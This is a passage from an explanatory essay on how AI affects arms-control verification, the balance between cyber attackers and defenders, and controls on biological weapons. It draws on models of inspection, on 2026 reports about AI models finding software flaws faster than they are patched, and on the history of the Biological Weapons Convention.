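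Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the arms-limit model, some agreements fail even when detection is certain, because a cheat gets a full year's gain before anyone reacts. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state can react almost as soon as arming begins, and it can pay the other side to hold back.

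### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American spies and satellites could not confirm the suspension. Outsiders had discovered parts of the earlier programmes only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

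Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The CIA, which was helping Saddam's domestic opponents try to overthrow him, had agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

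Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections is much better than the evidence that this would have prevented the war. The United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years, so proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long. The Washington and London naval treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, even though they contained no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Allied supervisors in defeated Germany had shown that close inspection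 could work, but Britain would not accept it at home. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how low Britain's stocks of war material had run, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The third case is the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved enough for a closed deal. Satellites could not track medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. The ceiling rose partly because Soviet leaders had come to value their secrets less, having decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

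These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much an agreement might have saved, but not how much of the spending resulted from the trade-off.

### Missiles, microbes and computer chips

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two properties of dual-use technology. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors will see that has nothing to do with the agreement.

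| Technology | Is military use easy to distinguish? | How widely used? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, checked by satellites and later by inspectors too |
| Nuclear material | No, the same plant can supply a reactor or a bomb | Narrowly | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely in industry, narrowly in armed forces | A ban without a verification system |
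| AI | No | Increasingly widely | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

They call the combination of poor distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Their most detailed example is anti-satellite weapons. In talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would risk disclosing sensitive information about American space systems.

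Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, which make up 29 periods because some technologies changed category. They count 23 periods as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. They made these judgements themselves, and some are generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because states made no agreement to limit them, but it is not clear that any state wanted one.

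Vaynman's two papers also explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently. The 2019 paper attributes them to better satellites. The 2023 paper emphasises that the Soviet Union had begun putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. A 1971 American intelligence estimate supports the second explanation. Satellites improved in the same few years that Soviet missiles and rockets changed, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

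AI was not among the 24 technologies, so placing it in the dead zone is a prediction. Vaynman and Volpe reason that only the code would show what a military AI system is for, and that states would refuse to share code that could reveal how their other systems work. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, although violations would then be visible only after the damage was done.

The prediction fits software better than the computers that train it. War on the Rocks places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon can fit into an ordinary factory. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to find because it is large, needs a lot of power and cooling, and uses chips that few companies can supply. But outsiders cannot tell from its size whether it is being used for a commercial product, intelligence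 analysis or a weapon.

### What AI adds to the problem

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines how new technology affects what a state can see without the other side's help, how well it can show the other side exactly what it has collected, and how easily the other side can hide. She concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely, while AI on balance makes them less likely.

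AI improves what a state can detect on its own. It can check satellite images, and it can search seismic records for a small nuclear test much faster than people can. If this raises detection above the floor, the parties can make a closed deal without having to argue about inspectors.

Where the parties still need inspections, AI tends to reduce how much inspection a host will accept. A host can choose a human inspector's route, but it cannot control where she looks or find out what she remembers. A fixed camera is easier to accept because both sides can agree on where it points and on its resolution. With AI, the host may know exactly what data it handed over but not what the other side's software can infer from it. Explaining the software would reveal the inspecting state's secrets. Vaynman suggests that rival states could build a specialised monitoring tool together, so that both understand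 its limits.

War on the Rocks describes how this could affect an agreement on AI training. Regular reports of chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine both with electricity use, job advertisements and scientific publications to estimate when the next model will be ready, even though the agreement only required checking whether a training run had exceeded a limit.

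The inspecting state can also keep the data and analyse it later with better software. Suppose inspections today add 0.4 to the value of an attack for each point of detection, as in the second row of the first table, and the host expects future software to triple that amount. The ceiling then falls from 25% to about 8%, which is below the floor. The host would refuse the deal now, even though nobody can yet extract the secrets it is worried about. A promise to delete the data would help only if the host could check that no copies remained.

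A War on the Rocks article proposes that monitoring systems separate proof of compliance from all other information, and let the inspected party verify what the systems collect, keep and disclose. Cryptography offers some ways to do this. The article leaves open whether such systems would work against a determined state.

AI could also make inspections easier to accept by exposing secrets before any inspector arrives. Vaynman argues that satellites have this effect, because a visit reveals less once a rival knows where a base is and what it contains. The same would apply to anything AI can infer from public data. Her pessimism about AI also rested partly on its tendency to make strange mistakes, which is less of a problem now than it was in 2021. But better software can also learn more from the same records, so the worry about inference has grown.

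### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

The locations of nuclear weapons are the secrets that matter most. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making sure enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. States protect missile silos, which are easy to find, with concrete and steel, and they protect mobile launchers and submarines by hiding them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors were weakening both kinds of protection. If they are right, information that helps a rival count mobile launchers could also help it destroy them.

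To destroy a launcher, an attacker must find it, distinguish it from trucks and decoys, and hit it before it moves too far. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. The area where the launcher could be grows with the square of the time since the attacker last saw it.

| Time from last sighting to explosion | Distance the launcher could have driven | Warheads needed to cover the area |
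|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | About 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | At least 25 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | At least 100 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | At least 400 |

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a mobile launcher has time to move even if the attacker knows its exact position when firing. The attacker could overcome this by redirecting the missile in flight or firing from much closer. Roads and terrain would also limit where the launcher could go. AI can shorten the delay between taking a picture and recognising the launcher, but it cannot make a satellite pass overhead more often.

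The attacker also has to find nearly all the launchers. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will miss five on average and has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. At 99% for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only 37%.

Submarines are harder to find because radar and light do not travel far through seawater. The attacker has to rely mostly on sound, follow each submarine for weeks and keep weapons within reach of it. AI could pick out faint patterns in the sound from many underwater microphones, and Vaynman mentions swarms of small sensing vehicles as another possibility. The attacker would still have to place the sensors across a very large area of ocean, and a single missed submarine may carry a dozen or more missiles.

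Sceptics point out that states hiding weapons can adapt by building tunnels and decoys, jamming radar and moving between satellite passes. Andrew Du and colleagues showed in 2022 that printed patterns on or around a car could hide it from software searching aerial images. Lieber and Press used the example of North Korea, which is much smaller than Russia or China and has fewer roads to watch. A leader planning a first strike would also have to trust the country's survival to a system that nobody could fully test in advance.

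For the larger nuclear powers, the sceptics seem to have the better argument so far, but fear of a first strike could do damage even if it is mistaken. A state that thinks its rival can find its launchers may spread them out, give local commanders authority to fire, or prepare to launch at the first warning. It is also unlikely to accept monitoring that tracks where its launchers are.

### Counting missiles from orbit

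A treaty can limit this danger by counting launchers at their bases without tracking them on patrol. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, worked roughly this way. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every mobile launcher had a declared base, but Russia did not have to report the launchers' patrols.

In November 2025, three months before the treaty was due to expire, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a plan to keep the treaty's limits without on-site inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed that each side resume exchanging data, not interfere with the other's satellites, and display its weapons to those satellites on request. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means" and propose it because national technical means alone would not reveal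 enough.

| What satellites would check | What the host would have to do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo or submarine tube holds a missile | Open it at a time the other side chooses | Whether the contents are a decoy or a covering |
| Bombers at air bases | Paint identifying codes on them | Little, if the weather is clear |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and show them at base | How many are on patrol, and where |
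| Warheads on a missile | Uncover the missile's front section | Whether each object is a warhead or a decoy |
| Warheads in storage | Declare the sites and restrict traffic | Small transfers, and sites not declared |

AI's role would be fairly modest. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, would watch the air bases while software detected and counted the bombers. When the sky cleared, the software would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes. At warhead stores, the software would compare radar echoes from successive passes to find ground that vehicles had disturbed. The host could lay compacted sand or metal chains across the access roads to make tracks easier to see.

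The plan avoids much of the trade-off because a satellite hundreds of kilometres away can collect only limited information, and the host decides what to uncover. But the plan is also less likely to detect small violations. That may be acceptable for two countries that each deploy about 1,700 warheads, since a few dozen extra would change little. It would be much riskier if they had agreed to keep only fifty each.

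Morić and Korda point out that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. This is encouraging, but American analysts were also drawing on secret intelligence and on knowledge from years of inspections, which becomes less useful as forces change. Commercial satellite images, which the parties could publish as evidence, cannot always show whether an open submarine tube contains a missile, even at a resolution of 30 centimetres. Planet's withdrawal of its Iran images in 2026 is also a reason not to depend on one country's companies.

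New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the treaty's limits, and in 2025 he offered to keep them for another year, so in the model's terms he was offering a closed deal after rejecting an open one.

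Washington's main objection was that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal is growing and which has refused to limit it. This had little to do with monitoring. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

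Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A commitment this general includes no numerical limit that could be checked by satellite.

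## Does AI favour attackers over defenders in cyberspace?

The satellites, cameras and archives that inspectors use run on software, and so do the power grids that states have promised not to sabotage. Nearly all software contains mistakes. Some, called vulnerabilities or security flaws, let an outsider read, change or destroy what the program handles. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Attackers write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, while defenders write patches, corrected versions of the program that users then have to install.

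AI can now do much of the searching for software flaws, for both attackers and defenders. If it helps attackers more, states will have the same reasons to strike early and distrust each other as in Jervis's account of 1914. But defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them, and which side gains more depends partly on how many flaws each could already find.

### A hundred flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It compares defence to a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Software is similar, because an attacker can still get in through the flaws that the defender missed.

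Their model counts "zero days", which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Call the total number of flaws N, the number the attacker's effort finds on average A, and the number the defender's effort finds D. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero days:

A × (N − D)/N

If an attacker and a defender both start with no effort to find software flaws and increase it equally, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds rises until each side finds half of all the flaws. It then falls, reaching zero once the defender finds them all.

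A small change to this calculation gives a risk instead of an average. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender misses is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
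|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

In the model, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that they help the defender, but slowly. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the defender is only as safe as when both found 1%. Defenders do better if an attack needs several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four zero days. The attacker's chance of holding at least four in the model is almost 100% when each side finds half the flaws, but under 2% when each finds 99%.

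Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. A RAND Corporation study found some support for this assumption among human researchers, but AI may change that, because attackers and defenders may use similar models that find similar mistakes. Overlap helps the defender. If the defender already knew about half of what the attacker found, the 63% in the first row would fall to 39%.

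The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them all the time, and AI lets them write more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe are therefore optimistic about the long run only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

### When patches come late

The model's least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops counting as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone still has to write, test and release a patch, and then every user has to install it. Releasing the patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

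Suppose that, before an attacker strikes, defenders fix only a fraction f of the flaws they find. A given flaw is then open to attack with probability p(1 − fp). In the next table, p stays at 99.9%, the best case above, and only f varies.

| Share of discovered flaws fixed in time | Flaws open to the attacker, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
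| 99% | 1.1 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50 | Almost 100% |

Failing to patch one in a hundred vulnerabilities undoes most of the benefit of finding nearly all of them. If defenders find vulnerabilities but fix half or fewer of them in time, every improvement in the tools that both sides use helps the attacker.

Many organisations are slow to improve their security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that have old software and few security staff, and that rarely patch promptly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

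This neglect was partly rational, because skilled hackers were scarce and most small firms were not worth their time. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of a hacker's labour and has a 2% chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $1,000, which is less than the attack costs. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's software is no less secure. Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose such firms to many more attacks and to shorten the time they have to install a patch.

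### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits for them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but on 7 April it launched a programme (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026) that gave a group of companies and open-source developers access so that they could fix important software first.

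Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

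These totals do not show how many flaws remain. A test Anthropic ran later in the year gives a rough idea of p. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude models old versions of four programs to see whether the models could rediscover 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have remembered the bugs from their training data. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall, Mythos 5.2 found five.

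A rate between a half and three-quarters would put AI near the top of the curve, where the attacker holds the most zero days. The real rate is probably lower, because somebody had already found all 21 bugs and undiscovered bugs may be harder to find. In that case, further improvements in the models would help attackers for some time.

The same test also offers some hope for defenders. Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21 bugs when the researchers told it which rule a program was supposed to obey, and 11 when it had to work out the rule from the code. Developers know more than outsiders about what their programs should do. But they do not know in advance which rule the code breaks, so the test overstates their advantage.

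The balance also depends on who has access to the better tools. In the model, if defenders find half the flaws and attackers find only a tenth, attackers hold 5 zero days on average, compared with 25 if both sides find half. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave its users this kind of head start, at least over attackers without a comparable AI model. The head start only helps if those users fix the flaws they find before attackers catch up.

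### The backlog

In May, Techzine reported that developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some of the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap was much wider by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counted 5,276 valid entries in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them, about 4%, as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers without yet recording a fix, and had yet to report the remaining 193.

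The magazine took its figures from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the record look much worse by comparing the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings. This comparison is unfair because the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's ledger also leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. Even for open source, 217 may be too low, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and the company updates its ledger only occasionally.

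Still, there is a backlog of unchecked findings. Anthropic admitted in October that it did not have enough people to check everything Claude had found, and it began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

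The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 two months later. Garrity thinks this happened because other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, though some may be flaws that Claude reported twice. If Garrity is right, separate searches are starting to find the same flaws. That would help defenders who patch quickly, but attackers would be more likely to find flaws that slower defenders have been told about and not yet patched.

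Large software companies are coping better, but with difficulty. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft fixed over a thousand flaws in November. But *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA* (2026) reports that *ProPublica* found Mythos was exposing Microsoft's bugs faster than the company's engineers could fix them. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program.

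### Few flaws attacked, but sooner

By mid-November the public catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers had exploited only about 1.4% of the new flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Flaws found with AI do not seem especially dangerous. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI in the first half of the year.

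This is evidence against April's most alarming predictions. But a steady share of a doubled total means that roughly twice as many flaws are under attack. The figure also covers only published flaws and detected attacks, so it leaves out any zero day that an attacker is still using in secret. Google said in 2026 that it had stopped a criminal group that used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw, according to *AI Just Broke One of Software's Oldest Rules*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill.

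Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and Clubic reports that it has fallen further since. About 23% of exploited flaws were first attacked on or before the day of publication, when a patch may not have been available.

The XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration, is an example of the worst case. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, one of which gives an outsider full control without a password, and recorded the first attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in an American government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March, so f is zero for the shops that still use the device. Their only remedies are to disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

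Defenders can fix the most urgent flaws first. Since June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines that anyone can reach from the internet. If defenders choose well, they can keep f high for the few flaws that matter, but nobody knows beforehand which 1.4% of flaws those will be.

### Contests and proofs

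Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders are rare. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 of them, run on a commercial training platform. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent to attack and one to defend, both using Claude Sonnet 4.

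| Outcome | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defence looks much stronger than attack in the second row, but that row counts patches that broke the service, which are of little use. The two stricter measures showed no statistically significant difference between the sides, though with only 46 results the analysis could have missed a fairly large one. The defenders also had full control of their machines from the start, and today's models are far stronger than Claude Sonnet 4. The contests are therefore evidence that a defender who is present and able to act can keep up with an attacker, but they offer little guidance about an organisation that takes months to patch.

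Mathematical proof could help more in the long run, because it can rule out a whole class of flaw instead of finding examples one at a time. The technique, called formal verification, starts with a precise statement of what a program must never do, then proves that no permitted input can make the program do it. This used to take experts years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make it cheap. A language model may write nonsense, but a small, reliable program called a proof checker rejects any proof that contains an error, and the model can try again.

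In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, tested the idea on 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026), Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into formal statements, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. When a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug it found appeared only with an image file of about 64 megabytes, which ordinary testing was unlikely to try.

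The proofs cover particular properties and inputs, on one type of processor and in a simulated version of the Linux operating system. A program that never crashes can still send a password to the wrong person. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that somebody must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything its users will do. A proved library also does not protect old devices, such as the supermarket controllers, until somebody installs it on them.

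### The next few years and the long run

People who expect defenders to win tend to focus on the long run. Software contains a finite number of flaws, its owner can search for them before release, and proofs can permanently rule out some kinds. Those who expect attackers to win usually point to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, said in March that the battle over vulnerabilities was being lost.

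These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different periods and different defenders. A company that checks its code with AI before release and updates its customers' machines automatically may already be better off. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment probably is not, and it could stay exposed for as long as the equipment lasts. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the discovery of vulnerabilities has improved much faster than their repair, which for now favours attackers against anyone who patches slowly, though this disadvantage may not be permanent.

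*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side is ahead. The balance can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack, and the aim is to help defence whatever the answer. That is reasonable advice for a security agency, but governments deciding whether to trust a rival will form some view of the balance anyway, and they will do so during the transition, when the news is mostly about unfixed flaws.

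### Inspectors' equipment needs patches too

An attacker who breaks into a monitoring system may be able to hide a violation or fake one. The AI-assisted work on RSA threatens signatures made with short keys, but a mistake in the software that checks signatures can let an attacker forge them even when the keys are long. Mythos Preview found such a mistake in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that computers rely on to identify a public key's owner, and so impersonate a bank's website.

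Special hardware has similar problems. Caliptra is a design for a chip's root of trust, the component that makes sure the chip starts only approved software. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers, using AI to review the code, found a flaw in its update process that could let the chip run unverified software. Both discoveries show that AI can find serious mistakes in the kind of code on which a treaty's monitoring equipment would depend, though neither shows that any such equipment was vulnerable.

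Treaty equipment is likely to be slow to patch. It may sit in a sealed case for months between inspections, and the host has good reason to examine every update in case the inspectors have added something that spies on the plant. Two rivals could easily take longer to agree on a patch than a British business takes to install one. But a camera that only takes, signs and stores pictures needs far less software than an office computer, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification. Both sides could run the proof checker themselves without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

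### Naming the attacker

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, meeting under the United Nations, agreed on voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly support an operation that deliberately damages another's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms, but no inspectorate checks whether they comply, so any punishment depends on establishing which state was responsible for an attack.

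Murphy and Stone explain that investigators have often identified attackers from human traces, such as habits in the design of exploits, reused malicious code and where attacks came from. An AI agent that writes new code for every target would leave fewer of these traces, and it might copy another group's habits to mislead investigators. It could also leave new traces, such as in the records of the company whose model it used. There is little evidence so far about which effect is larger.

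Governments still name those they hold responsible for cyberattacks. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets. Investigators found XWEB controllers among the compromised equipment. The largest recent case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Two firms that trace cryptocurrency blamed a North Korean group within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI agreed on 31 October and listed 628 addresses linked to the stolen money.

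Thieves who move cryptocurrency leave a public record of every transfer, so this case was easier to attribute than most. But the FBI named no individuals and did not establish how the thieves got in, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). Monitorul de Galati's *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord în jaful* (2026) adds that the FBI did not publish its evidence. North Korea has denied earlier accusations of this kind. Within hours of the FBI's statement, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

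A more convincing attribution might not have achieved much. North Korea was already under extensive sanctions for its nuclear and missile programmes, so there was little trade left to cut off. The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, but naming it did not prevent a theft four times as large. In the arms-limit model, q may be close to 100%, but R and P are so close that North Korea loses little by being caught.

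Losing the money did hurt the thieves. Companies that issue cryptocurrencies, including Tether and Circle, helped freeze close to $3 billion within the first day. If detection is certain and the discount factor is 0.9, stealing $6.3 billion pays unless the punishment costs the thief at least $700 million in every later year. Freezing $3 billion lowers that threshold to about $370 million. Defenders can improve their chances of freezing stolen money by slowing down risky actions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) suggests limiting the rate of transfers and requiring a person to approve them. Delaying very large withdrawals by a few hours would inconvenience honest customers, but it would give an exchange time to stop a theft before anyone had to decide whom to punish.

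## Does AI weaken the controls on biological weapons?

Synthesis screening also holds up risky transactions until somebody has checked them. Companies that make DNA to order examine each sequence and each customer before shipping. This is one of the few points at which anyone can stop a private person from building a biological weapon. Governments are bound by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly every state has joined, but the convention has no inspectors.

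AI could weaken screening directly, by helping people design sequences that the software does not recognise. The Convention has no inspections to evade, but AI could make cheating more rewarding and enable more people to cheat.

### A treaty with no inspectorate

The Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether something is legal therefore depends on its purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make bombs.

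The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation with several hundred staff that inspects factories, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva. Its members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but only about half do. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported, and only China voted with it.

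The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and then broke it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases formed a line downwind of a military plant. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

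Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, still gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). This is hard to test, because armies may also have avoided these weapons for military reasons: the weapons act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops. If so, AI that made them more controllable would remove a restraint that is separate from the treaty.

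### Why a fermenter is harder to judge than a missile silo

The technology partly explains the lack of inspectors. A missile silo has one use, stays in place and is visible in satellite pictures. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme, and looks the same from outside either way. An inspector who gets inside may find only the peaceful product, because the staff can clean the tank before she arrives. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and look for a shortfall, but microbes multiply, so an exact inventory proves little. Such equipment is also common throughout industry, which puts biotechnology in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

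In the 1990s the members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the other states did not go ahead without it. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they were arguing that useful monitoring needed more access than they could safely give.

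Supporters of the protocol, including American allies in Europe, thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. The arms-limit model supports their view if the gain from cheating is modest. If the gain is large, a few visits a year to announced sites might not be enough to deter cheating.

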